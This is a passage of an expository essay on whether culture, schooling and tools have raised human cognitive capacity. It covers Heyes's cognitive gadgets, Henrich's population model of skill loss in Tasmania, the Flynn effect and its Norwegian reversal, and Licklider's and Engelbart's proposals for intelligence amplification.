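Heyes gives a similar account of mindreading. Children learn its foundations by interacting with their parents and other adults, and refine it later by talking with friends and reading fiction. Her account also covers explicit rules about whom to learn from, such as copying the boat builder with the biggest fleet. These rules vary between cultures. Fijians, for example, are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education.

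### Objections to cognitive gadgets

Critics have challenged Heyes with evidence from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, so researchers can compare the two groups to estimate a trait's heritability, the share of its variation associated with genetic differences. In a 2005 study of 1,116 pairs of five-year-old twins, Claire Hughes and her colleagues found that environmental differences explained most of the variation in mindreading, which is consistent with Heyes's view. The psychologist Marco Del Giudice, commenting on Heyes's book, accused her of choosing evidence selectively and of applying a double standard to the heritability of imitation and mindreading.

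Heritability is a poor guide to where an ability came from. Genes build the human hand, but the number of fingers has low heritability because most people with fewer than ten have lost some in accidents. Reading has high heritability in countries where nearly all children go to school, although nobody inherits a mechanism for it.

Brain scans have similar limits. Someone who did not know the history of writing might take the visual word form area for an inborn reading organ. Finding a brain area specialized for mindreading or language therefore does not prove that genes specialized it. Heyes's supporters also cannot infer that learning created the brain's responses to other people's actions just because training alters them. Reading may also be a misleading model for language, since children need years of lessons to read but learn to talk without any.

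The economist Robin Hanson accepts much of Heyes's account. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he reasons that if some basic mental abilities are only a few thousand years old, human nature could change quickly again, even without new technology. He also worries that people could lose valuable gadgets through cultural drift. One reader objected that a genetic capacity to acquire gadgets does not imply that the process is fast or that the mind is endlessly malleable.

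In Heyes's account, a child acquires a mental mechanism, or "gadget", gradually, through years of dealing with many people, and cannot simply copy it from someone else. A new gadget would therefore probably need generations to spread. Literacy took about 5,000 years to reach most of humanity, though determined societies have recently used schools to spread an existing gadget within a few decades.

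Thinking skills could also change rapidly without anyone planning to improve them. Heyes writes that cognitive gadgets "were not designed by human minds", even though people rather than genes produced them. She believes that deliberate design has shaped tools and ideas more than it has shaped mental mechanisms. A way of thinking may spread because the people who have it attract more pupils, even if no one understands how it works.

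Reading combines design with this blind process. People deliberately invented scripts and reading lessons, but nobody planned the connections that form in a child's visual cortex. Teachers can improve the lessons by seeing which pupils learn, so people can deliberately improve their thinking, though they still can't specify the mechanism itself. Heyes's theory therefore weakens Yudkowsky's claim that culture did not change the mind's basic machinery, but it is consistent with his narrower point that people have never engineered that machinery as they engineer a computer.

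### Executive function with and without school

Heyes counts executive function as part of the genetic starter kit but accepts that culture has expanded it. Executive function includes working memory, so an improvement in it would come close to passing the capacity test. In *The cultural construction of "executive function"*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave standard tests to 283 children and teenagers with very different amounts of schooling.

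Seventy-six of the children were British. Another 134 lived in the Kunene region, on the border of Namibia and Angola; 70 of them attended good schools and 64 had never been to school. The remaining 73 were Tsimane children in Bolivia, whose teachers often did not share a language with them. In one test, children sorted cards by one feature, such as colour, and then had to sort them by another, such as shape. British children almost always managed the switch by age five.

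| Children over ten | Kept using the old rule |
|---|---|
| British | none |
| Kunene, in school | 1 of 41 |
| Tsimane, limited schooling | 6 of 31 |
| Kunene, never in school | 7 of 20 |

At least 90 percent of each group passed the initial sorting task, which showed that they understood it. Unschooled teenagers are also unlikely to have less self-control than a British five-year-old since, as Kroupin and colleagues point out, ten-year-olds in rural Kunene look after livestock and younger children. The card test measures readiness to follow an arbitrary rule and then abandon it, which pupils practise constantly and herders seldom need.

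In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Taking a second look at executive function* (2025), Henrich, one of the researchers, called Kunene "a kind of natural experiment" and said the results suggest that the development is "really about schooling". But the published study leaves the causal role of schooling unconfirmed. The two Kunene groups came from closely related peoples, but, as among the Vai, nobody had assigned children to school. The British children differed from all the others in much besides schooling, including wealth and perhaps nutrition.

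The memory results are more informative about basic capacity. When children repeated lists of unrelated words, 27 of the 76 British children managed more than four, compared with 7 of 207 in the other three groups. Four items is roughly the limit of working memory without tricks such as silently rehearsing the list, and Kroupin and colleagues suspect that the British children had learned them. After adjustment for age and sex, schooled Kunene children remembered about 0.14 more words than unschooled ones, a difference too small to be reliable.

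The gap between schooled and unschooled children was much larger when they had to repeat a list backwards. Nine in ten schooled Kunene children could reverse at least two words, while many unschooled children could not do so even after four explanations with examples. If schooling had enlarged the memory store, it should have helped with lists in the original order too, so the results fit better with schooled children having learned to rearrange arbitrary material.

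Research that compares children by school grade has found smaller effects. PsyPost's *Formal schooling boosts executive functions beyond natural maturation* describes a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that attending school improved executive function modestly but consistently. The two sets of results are compatible because an extra year of school is a much smaller change than growing up with schools rather than without them. They also show why heritability can mislead, since scores on these tests are highly heritable in Western populations, where almost everyone has been to school.

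### Where new ideas come from

Muthukrishna and Henrich argue against the view that innovation is mostly the work of geniuses. At least 22 people had made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus and Robert Chambers and travelling among islands. Charles Goodyear discovered how to toughen rubber when some touched a hot stove, but he saw the value of the accident because he already knew about the rubber industry's problems. Muthukrishna and Henrich selected these examples, and they acknowledge that nobody has systematically measured how much innovation comes from luck, small improvements or the recombination of existing ideas.

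On their account, people innovate faster when they can learn from more people, copy them more accurately, and differ more in what they try. More contact is not always better, because people lose their variety when they all copy the same successful person. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions also help crowds reach better decisions.

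Some innovations improve the collective brain itself, and so pass the reinvestment test. Writing and printing let people learn from others they never meet, and teaching makes copying more accurate. Familiarity with one tool can also make the next one easier to think of. In an experiment that Muthukrishna and Henrich describe, researchers hid honey in holes drilled in logs. Chimpanzees from communities that already used dipping sticks made sticks to reach it, while those from other communities ignored or threw away a ready-made stick, even when the researchers left it in the hole.

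Muthukrishna and Henrich also believe that the collective brain makes its members individually smarter, and they offer this as an explanation of rising intelligence test scores. In their view, people become smarter by gaining access to more concepts, techniques and habits of thought, which does not require a larger working memory.

### How many people it takes to keep a skill

Henrich (2004) had already expressed part of this argument mathematically in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. In his model, N people learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, by trying to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than the expert because they miss or misunderstand details, but a few end up better through luck or experiment. The next generation then copies the best of these learners.

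The copying loss, a, is the amount by which a learner typically falls short of the expert. The spread, b, measures how much learners' guesses differ. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side. If the curve peaks at m, the probability that one person's skill is below x is

exp(−e^(−(x − m)/b))

The probability that all N people are below x is this expression raised to the power N. The result is another Gumbel curve with the same spread, but its peak has moved up to m + b ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. This curve describes the best person in the group. Since the average of a Gumbel curve is 0.577b above its peak, the change over one generation follows in four steps:

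1. The average skill before copying is m + 0.577b.
2. The expected skill of the best person is m + b ln N + 0.577b.
3. Copies of that person peak at a below their skill, so they average m + b ln N + 0.577b − a + 0.577b.
4. Subtracting the first average from the third line gives the change:

change in average skill = −a + b(0.577 + ln N)

The average rises only if the second term is larger than a, which requires

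N > e^(a/b − 0.577)

For a skill with a/b = 7.5, the threshold is about 1,015 learners. A smaller group gradually loses the skill, even if its members are as intelligent as those of a larger group. For an easier skill with a/b = 5, about 83 learners are enough. The table gives the change per generation in units of b.

| Learners | Easier skill (a/b = 5) | Harder skill (a/b = 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.18 | −2.32 |
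| 1,000 | +2.48 | −0.02 |
| 10,000 | +4.79 | +2.29 |
| 100,000 | +7.09 | +4.59 |

Each tenfold increase in population adds b × ln 10, or about 2.3b, to the change in skill per generation. Going from 100 learners to 1,000 takes 900 more people, while going from 10,000 to 100,000 takes 90,000 more for the same benefit. If the population stays constant, skill rises by the same amount each generation. Even if the population doubled every generation, ln N would rise by only 0.69 each time, and skill would grow roughly as the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth.

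This is a weak form of reinvestment, but the calculation is limited because Henrich's scale has no fixed unit of usefulness, and a small gain in skill might sometimes have a very large practical effect. Data on modern cities also look more favourable to large populations. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite research in which larger cities have more patents and inventors per person, although inventive people may move to large cities for other reasons.

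### Tasmania and Oceania

Henrich developed the equation to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including fishing nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

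Archaeologists had also found signs that Tasmanians lost some of their technology over time. At Rocky Cape, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools then disappeared. Fish bones vanished from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, though one archaeologist has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

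Henrich's equation can account for both trends, because a fall in N may push a difficult skill below its threshold while an easy one continues to improve. He starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians and excludes children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given skill, which leaves about 800 learners. If a/b were 7.5, their average skill would fall by 0.24b per generation. That ratio is only illustrative, because Henrich had no measurements of a or b for any tool. He assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities, and rejects an earlier archaeologist's description of Tasmanian history as a "slow strangulation of the mind".

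He also compares Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is colder, to test whether climate could explain the Tasmanians' simple toolkit. The Fuegians made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process with seven different tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) dispute almost every part of this. They argue that bone points are the only type of artifact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and grinding the end. Tasmanians continued to produce woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues describe the canoes as seaworthy, while Henrich calls some of them crude rafts.

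They also doubt that learners copy the best person available. In many small societies, children learn mainly from their parents, and simulations of learning only from a parent show no effect of population size. Henrich had anticipated part of this objection. If people copy the expert only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change is p times as large but the threshold stays the same. That answer fails when p is zero, and it does not cover people who copy whatever is most common. People could also make up for the loss of an expert by practising more.

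The best evidence for Henrich's view comes from Oceania. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tool, and more complex ones. Malekula, the smallest, had about 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, while Hawaii, the largest, had about 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii had about 250 times as many people but only five to six times as many kinds of tool, which fits the idea of diminishing returns from extra people. Better-connected islands also tended to have more kinds of tool.

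Mark Collard, one of Henrich's critics, had himself found a similar link. According to *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, population size accounted for 27 percent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 percent of the variation in the number of tool parts across 40 small-scale food-producing groups. The risk of food shortages did not explain the result. However, neither this study nor the Oceanian one took specialization into account. Larger societies can support full-time potters or boatbuilders, whose extra practice could produce the same correlation without Henrich's mechanism.

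Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size against at least one rival explanation. The Oceanian study and Collard's supported a link with population. The other six did not, and most of those found that toolkits varied with environmental risk instead. How people live may partly explain the disagreement, since *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* mentions a suggestion that population size matters more among food producers than among hunter-gatherers. That would not undermine the Oceanian evidence, but it would weaken the explanation of Tasmania, whose people were hunter-gatherers.

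Laboratory experiments have also given mixed results on whether people improve more when they can learn from more predecessors. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite three sets of experiments in which they did, on difficult tasks. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four people from the previous round. Of these three groups, only those who saw one person's work made planes that flew further over successive rounds, and they improved no more than people working alone. Participants who saw several people's work had better planes available to copy, but the extra designs may have overloaded their working memory.

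## The rise and stall of IQ scores

An IQ score compares a person with other people. Before publishing a test, psychologists give it to a large group chosen to represent the population, then set that group's average at 100 and its standard deviation at 15. Someone who scores one standard deviation above the average has an IQ of 115. Every so often the publisher repeats this norming with a new sample and resets the average to 100, so the average score does not show whether people have improved since the last norming.

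In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn found a hidden improvement in IQ test performance by looking at people who had taken two tests with norms from different years. They scored higher on the older test because its norms came from an earlier sample that had done less well. Reason's *People Are Getting Dumber* reports that he calculated a rise of 14 points for Americans between 1932 and 1978, or about three points a decade. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

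Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples of almost four million people in total, from 31 countries and the years 1909 to 2013. They separated fluid tests, which require reasoning but little knowledge, from crystallized tests, which measure knowledge such as the meanings of words. Spatial tests require people to rotate objects mentally, and full-scale scores combine several kinds of test. The table converts their yearly rates into gains over a 30-year generation. The last column shows how many of the older generation an average person in the younger generation would outscore.

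| Type of test | Points per year | Points per generation | Share of older generation outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | 0.41 | 12.3 | 79% |
| Spatial | 0.30 | 9.0 | 73% |
| Full-scale | 0.28 | 8.4 | 71% |
| Crystallized | 0.21 | 6.3 | 66% |

The pace of the rise varied. Full-scale IQ scores rose 7.2 points a decade in the 1920s but only 2.1 between 1935 and 1947. The rate was 3.0 from then until 1976 and 2.3 afterward.

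Full-scale IQ scores rose by about 30 points over the century. Science Norway points out that, if this gain is taken literally, an average person from 1900 would have scored low enough in 2000 to be diagnosed with mild intellectual disability. That is hard to believe of the people who ran the farms, railways and parliaments of 1900, so the scores must exaggerate the change in intelligence or reflect something narrower than intelligence.

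### Proposed causes

Flynn thought that people had learned the habit of sorting things into abstract categories and reasoning about imaginary cases, whereas earlier generations had used their intelligence on the concrete world. According to Scientific American's *Can We Keep Getting Smarter?*, he traced the change to the industrial revolution, which brought mass education, smaller families and jobs that required abstract principles. One of his examples was a test question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. A child in 1900 might have answered that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, but full marks go to a child who says both are mammals. Flynn saw the same practical outlook in Luria's villagers, such as the man who would not separate the log from the tools.

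The pattern of gains fits this account. Raven's matrices, a typical test of fluid intelligence, consists of pattern-completion puzzles, and few people in 1900 would have seen anything like them.

Better nutrition and health could also explain large fluid gains, because malnutrition seems to harm reasoning more than knowledge. People grew taller over the same period, and children with fewer infections have more energy for brain development. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* (2026) reports that Denmark's early gains were largest among low scorers, as we would expect if the worst-fed children benefited most. Schools that concentrated on weaker pupils could have produced the same pattern. But nutrition and health should raise scores about equally from infancy onwards, and Pietschnig and Voracek found larger gains in adults than in children, so something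 later in life must have contributed too.

The other proposed causes have more trouble with the evidence:

- **Smaller families.** Parents with fewer children can give each one more attention. Since 1960, however, gains have been larger where fertility was higher, although national fertility is only a rough guide to family size.
- **Practice and guessing.** People have become more willing to guess on multiple-choice tests, and this accounts for part of the rise. But scores were already rising before such tests became common.
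- **Lead.** Removing lead from petrol and paint may have added four or five points in the United States after the 1970s. It can't explain gains made while exposure was still increasing.
- **Visual technology.** Television, computers and games might train people to analyse images. Yet the fastest gains came before any of these were widespread, and children in rural Kenya gained about 25 points between 1984 and 1998. Expert video game players did no better than other people on Raven's matrices.

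Pietschnig and Voracek favour a combination of causes for the rise in scores. When food is secure and fewer children die, families have fewer children and invest more in each, and schooling then builds on that investment. This explanation links several causes but does not show how much each contributed.

### What a year of school adds

Children who score well on intelligence tests tend to stay in education longer, so a correlation between schooling and IQ can't show that school raises IQ. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) therefore included only studies with one of three designs that reduce this problem, covering 42 datasets and more than 600,000 people.

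| Design | Comparison | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier score | People with similar early scores but different amounts of later education | 1.2 points |
| Change in the law | People before and after a rise in the length of compulsory schooling | 2.1 points |
| School-entry date | Children born on either side of the cutoff for starting school | 5.2 points |

One of the most informative school reforms took place in Norway, which extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972. Different areas made the change at different times, so young men of the same age had different amounts of schooling for reasons unrelated to their ability. Military tests at about 19 showed a gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of schooling. Studies of such reforms mainly show the effect on people who would otherwise have left school as early as possible, and others may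 gain less.

The third design works because children born days apart can start school a year apart. In a study of more than 12,000 Israeli children, a year of school raised scores on all twelve tests, by about twice as much as a year of growing older. But many tests in this group of studies covered material that schools teach directly. The gain was 6.2 points on those tests and 3.8 on the others. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies that followed the children into adulthood.

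The first design, by contrast, shows that gains can last. The estimated gain was 2.2 points per year of education for people retested at 18, but only 0.5 for people retested at 83. The design's weakness is that the early test measures ability imperfectly. If two teenagers get the same score, the one who later goes to university may have been abler but had a bad day, and would have done better on the second test anyway. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the estimated benefit of higher education shrinks once the model allows for such errors.

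Schooling raises scores, but it probably explains only part of the century's rise. If each extra year of schooling added two points, five more years would account for 10 of the 30 points. Even that estimate assumes the gains add up from year to year, which Ritchie and Tucker-Drob say nobody has rigorously tested.

### General ability or particular skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarize this tendency with a general factor, g, which some tests reflect better than others. If general ability had risen, scores should have gone up most on the tests that reflect g best.

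IQ scores have not risen most on the tests most closely related to general ability (g). Pietschnig and Voracek classed fluid tests as the least closely related to g and crystallized tests as the most, yet fluid scores rose about twice as fast. They compared only whole types of test, but *To g or Not to g?* (2026) compares individual subtests, using scores from children aged 7 to 15 in the Louisville Twin Study. The children's scores rose on both fluid and crystallized tests, but the gains were uneven and were not proportional to how well each subtest reflected g. *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* reports that gains in executive function among older Europeans between 2005 and 2022 were also independent of g.

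The gains are narrower than a rise in general ability would produce, but they are not confined to abstract puzzles. In the large meta-analysis, crystallized scores rose by about two points a decade. This contradicts Neuroanthropology's *The Flynn Effect* (2008), which maintains that the rise does not appear at all in vocabulary, arithmetic or general knowledge.

Schooling may work the same way. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* describes a study of Scots tested at 11 and again at about 70. The best-fitting model linked education directly to particular skills, without a rise in g.

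IQ scores are also hard to compare across generations because a test may not measure quite the same thing in each. For a fair comparison, people of equal ability from two generations should be equally likely to do well on every part of the test, which psychologists call measurement invariance. A vocabulary test loses this property when its words go out of use, because a young person may miss a question that an equally able grandparent would have found easy.

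The Norwegian armed forces have used an unchanged test since 1954, with sections on figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that the rise in scores until 1993 came mainly from the matrices, while the later fall came mainly from words and mathematics. They could not attribute either trend to a change in general ability. According to RiotIQ's summary of the same title, mathematics scores have dropped below their 1957 level, and the researchers blame outdated words and a shift in schools from hand calculation to mathematical concepts.

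Conscripts take this test without aids, and most have probably had little practice at matrix puzzles. Their higher matrix scores therefore reflect their own ability to solve a certain kind of unfamiliar problem. Reading the Vai script or training on the mental abacus did not reliably produce this much transfer. But a gain in one section out of three is poor evidence that any basic capacity increased.

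LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) summarizes Muthukrishna and Henrich's explanation of the rise. In their account, an IQ score measures how much a person has absorbed of the know-how and styles of thinking that matter in an industrial society, so they would not expect a change in basic capacity. Even Raven's matrices, which psychologists once thought free of culture, would measure something people learn.

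Helen Davis studied the Tsimane of Bolivia, some of whose villages had schools. Age accounted for about 52 percent of the variation in children's test scores where they could go to school, but less than 1 percent where they could not. This suggests that scores on these tests do not rise simply because children mature, though the villages may also have differed in other ways.

### The Dickens–Flynn model

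A large rise within a few generations was puzzling because twin studies had found IQ to be highly heritable, which seemed to leave the environment too little influence to explain it. In 2001 Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed that higher ability leads people into better surroundings, which raise their ability further.

Dickens and Flynn used basketball to illustrate how the environment can have a large effect even when heritability is high. A child who is slightly taller and quicker than average enjoys the game, plays more, joins a team and gets a coach, so a small genetic advantage becomes a large difference in skill. Identical twins raised apart may both attract coaches in this way, and a twin study would then attribute their whole advantage to genes, including the part that came from coaching.

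The same process can raise ability across a whole population. Suppose television makes basketball popular and everyone plays a little more. Each player then faces better opponents and has to improve to keep up, which makes the opponents improve too. Dickens and Flynn called this a social multiplier. For intelligence, the equivalent of better opponents might be more demanding conversation, schoolwork and jobs.

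A simplified calculation shows how far such a loop can go. Suppose an outside change, such as longer schooling, adds 3 points, and each point improves people's surroundings enough to add another 0.7. The successive gains are 3, 2.1, 1.47 and so on. After ten rounds they add up to 9.7 points, and they can never exceed

3 ÷ (1 − 0.7) = 10

The 0.7 is the reinvestment factor, k. Because it is below 1, the loop multiplies the original push and then settles. Scores keep rising only while the push keeps growing. If schooling stops getting longer and families stop getting smaller, scores level off. The multiplication also works in reverse, so a change that directly lowers scores by one point would eventually lower them by 3.3.

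These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has measured k for intelligence. Pietschnig and Voracek found that most of their results were compatible with the model, but no one had tested it directly. John Loehlin doubted that the feedback was strong enough to produce such large gains so quickly. David Rowe and Joseph Rodgers objected that the model did not properly account for changes in the spread of scores.

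Flynn also described a wider loop, in which education leads to innovation and social change, which in turn increase demand for education. Heiner Rindermann proposed a similar loop linking education, intelligence and economic growth. His later research suggested that education drives growth more than growth drives education, so the feedback from growth to education may be weak.

### The Norwegian reversal

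Norwegian men born in 1962 had an average IQ of 99.5 when the armed forces tested them at about 18 or 19. The average rose to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. Some researchers feared that less intelligent parents were having more children, or that immigration was lowering the average.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018), in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused*, tested these explanations by comparing brothers. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same two parents, so a younger brother should not tend to get better genes when the national average is rising or worse ones when it is falling. If the trend came only from changes in which families had children, it should disappear between brothers.

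Norwegian IQ scores rose and then fell within families as well as across them. They rose by about 0.20 points a year within families and 0.18 across them until the 1975 birth cohort, then fell by 0.33 and 0.34 points a year respectively. This close match depended on some statistical adjustments. *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2019) reports that a simpler analysis found the same turning point but a substantially smaller decline within families. The fuller analysis allowed for changes in the effect of birth order and for a growing number of men with missing scores, whose brothers tended to score low.

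This is strong evidence against a genetic explanation of either trend. The men in the main analysis were all born in Norway to Norwegian-born parents, so low-scoring immigrants could not have pulled down the average directly. The design also largely rules out causes that brothers mostly share, such as their parents' education and family size. The data also showed that more able men had more children than less able men. *Stability and change in male fertility patterns by cognitive ability* cites Swedish records with the same pattern.

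Comparing brothers can't show which environmental change was responsible, because schools, media habits, nutrition and health can all differ between a boy born in 1975 and his brother born in 1981. Immigration could still have had an indirect effect, for instance by changing conditions in classrooms. The comparison also can't show whether lower scores mean lower ability. If the words in the test had become old-fashioned, the younger brother would do worse on them, so the result is compatible with Nordmo and colleagues' finding that general ability did not fall.

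### The United States and recent research

American evidence is mixed. Elizabeth Dworak and her colleagues at Northwestern University analysed scores from 2006 to 2018. The Debrief reports that scores fell in three of four areas and rose in the fourth, mentally rotating objects. ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* notes that the steepest falls were among people aged 18 to 22 and people with less education. But the participants were volunteers who took a free online test, and the kind of person who takes it may have changed over the years. Dworak also warned that lower scores need not mean lower ability.

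Flynn and Michael Shayer, in contrast, found that Americans were still gaining about three points a decade between 1989 and 2014. Tests with carefully chosen norming samples now also suggest a slowdown. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* reports that the latest Wechsler adult test did not show the usual three-point gain per decade.

In *On the Reverse Flynn Effect*, Newport points to smartphones, which spread from about 2010 and which young adults use most. Smartphones may have contributed to the American decline, but they can't have started the Norwegian one, because the first men in the cohorts with falling scores took their test in the mid-1990s.

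If schooling, nutrition and medicine have already produced most of the gains they can, their effects should level off, which would explain why scores stopped rising but not why they fell. One proposed explanation for the falls is that people increasingly specialize, developing some abilities and neglecting others, which could weaken the correlations between abilities. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that these correlations weakened in Austria between 2005 and 2018 while scores rose. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold* (2024) attributes many of the apparent declines to this weakening.

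Changes in the tests and in what people practise don't easily explain every decline. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* reports that German students' reasoning scores fell over that decade on a test that measured the same thing in the earlier and later students. This is a problem for Muthukrishna and Henrich's account, because the later students had access to more information and more people online. But they had also lived through the pandemic's school closures, which may explain some of the fall.

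Successive generations of older Europeans are still improving in some abilities, though not all, according to SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*, which covers more than 128,000 people. Most were born before the mid-1970s, when Norwegian scores were still rising from one birth year to the next, so their gains are compatible with a decline among people born later.

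## Engelbart, Licklider and intelligence amplification

In the 1950s and 1960s, a few researchers tried to improve people's thinking with computers. This is usually called intelligence amplification, which means using machines to raise human problem-solving ability rather than building machines that think alone. The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider wanted computers to take over the routine parts of thinking. The engineer Douglas Engelbart wanted to redesign the way people worked, so that each improvement would help them make the next.

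### Licklider's working time

Licklider looked for a time-and-motion study of technical thinking and found none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think.

At one point Licklider needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise. Each experimenter had defined the speech-to-noise ratio differently, so he spent several hours converting their figures, and then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He spent more hours plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. He admitted that he often chose what to work on by whether the clerical work was manageable, not by whether he was capable of the thinking.

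Licklider recorded only his own work, and he hoped it was not typical. He kept less detailed records than he had planned because record-keeping was becoming his main activity. The 85 percent is the share of time he spent on preparation. It doesn't show how much that preparation contributed to his thinking, since someone plotting a graph by hand may get ideas along the way. If the figure is right, a machine that did all the preparation would still leave the other 15 percent, which limits how much faster the whole could go.

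Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers, which he compared to that between a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. People would set goals, form hypotheses and judge results, while the computer turned hypotheses into models, tested them against data and drew the graphs. The computers of 1960 responded too slowly for this. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and waits until next week for 47 seconds of calculation and a 20-foot sheet of numbers, by which time the battle would be over. A computer was also too expensive for one person to use, so he wanted many people to share it at once, an arrangement called time-sharing.

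Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to be temporary. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

### Engelbart's framework

Engelbart worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in Menlo Park, California. With modest funding from the Air Force and SRI, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he spent two years studying how computers might help people deal with complex problems. Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, argued that educated people are already "augmented", and that the thing to improve is a system with several parts:

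- **Language** is the set of concepts into which a person divides the world, with the symbols for them.
- **Artifacts** are physical objects, including those for handling symbols, such as pencils and computers.
- **Methodology** covers the procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems.
- **Training** brings the person's skill with the other three to the point where they are useful.

Engelbart treated a human and the language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained as one system, which he called H-LAM/T. He thought a change in one part could make changes worthwhile in all the others. His example was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that copied any passage the user swept it across. At first this would only save retyping. But a writer who could rearrange a draft easily might begin by putting down thoughts in any order. The writer might then keep files of notes to draw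 on, which would make more complicated ways of working practical.

The students in the research Perkins reviewed had such a machine, the word processor, and used it mostly to correct spelling. Engelbart's framework would attribute this to their receiving a new artifact without the necessary methods and training. But the framework is hard to test, because a disappointing result can always be blamed on a missing part of the system.

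*A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shorter version of his 1962 report, describes a progression from thinking with bare concepts to using symbols in the head, then marks on paper, then symbols that a machine rearranges. A herder who has number words can remember that there are twenty-seven sheep, while one without them would have to remember what every sheep looked like. Engelbart suspected that the tools people have for handling symbols affect both their language and their thinking. He could not yet give people a much better tool, so he tested the effect of a worse one by tying a pencil to a brick.

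Engelbart timed the writing of a single sentence, "Augmentation is fundamentally a matter of organization."

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Typewriter | 7 seconds |
| Ordinary pencil | 20 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, large writing | 42 seconds |
| Pencil tied to a brick, normal size | 65 seconds |

Writing a sentence at normal size with a pencil tied to a brick took more than three times as long as with an ordinary pencil, and writing it twice tired the hand. Engelbart asked what civilization would have been like if nobody had ever had a handier pencil. He thought that governments and merchants would have kept different records, that people would have designed symbols needing fewer strokes, and that the effort of writing out long arguments would have discouraged many from developing new ideas. In a later talk, quoted in *Writing Bricks* (Roach, 2024), he called it happenstance that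 our bodies and tools let us write as fast as we do.

The timings show only that attaching a brick to a pencil slows handwriting. The rest is a thought experiment, and Engelbart claimed only that it gave his argument some intuitive support. It is most plausible for societies, which need archives and written criticism. The Vai study gives little reason to think that making a pencil easier to use helps a person reason better.

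Engelbart did not claim to improve the brain either. He at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplification", which came from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, but accepted it in 1963 on the understanding that it implied no attempt to increase native intelligence. The system as a whole would show more intelligence than an unaided person could. He was therefore not trying to pass the capacity test. He did not think he needed to, because he had judged in his 1962 report that intelligence was unlikely to limit people's effectiveness. He saw no reason why better systems should not bring gains as large as those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing ships.

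### Bootstrapping

Engelbart planned to get such gains quickly by bootstrapping, in which a team builds tools that help it build better tools. He recommended starting with four to six people who would work on becoming better at their own job. They would first make it easy to write and rearrange simple notes and diagrams on a screen, then work up to computer programming, using each new tool as soon as it worked. Later the programme would divide into one group that made tools for the researchers and another that adapted the results for everybody else.

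Engelbart gave nine reasons for choosing programmers as the first people to augment. Among them were that programmers often work alone, that their material is already in a form a computer can process, and that it's easy to check whether a program runs. The last reason was that the research would require a great deal of programming, so faster programmers would speed it up.

Engelbart wrote that most people who thought about computers as aids to thinking imagined only a "one-pass improvement", in which the machine helps with a task but leads to no further improvement. He expected a cycle in which better ways of handling symbols would let people form better concepts, which they could then use to organize still more powerful ways of handling symbols. In effect, he was betting that the reinvestment factor k was high, but he did not estimate it.

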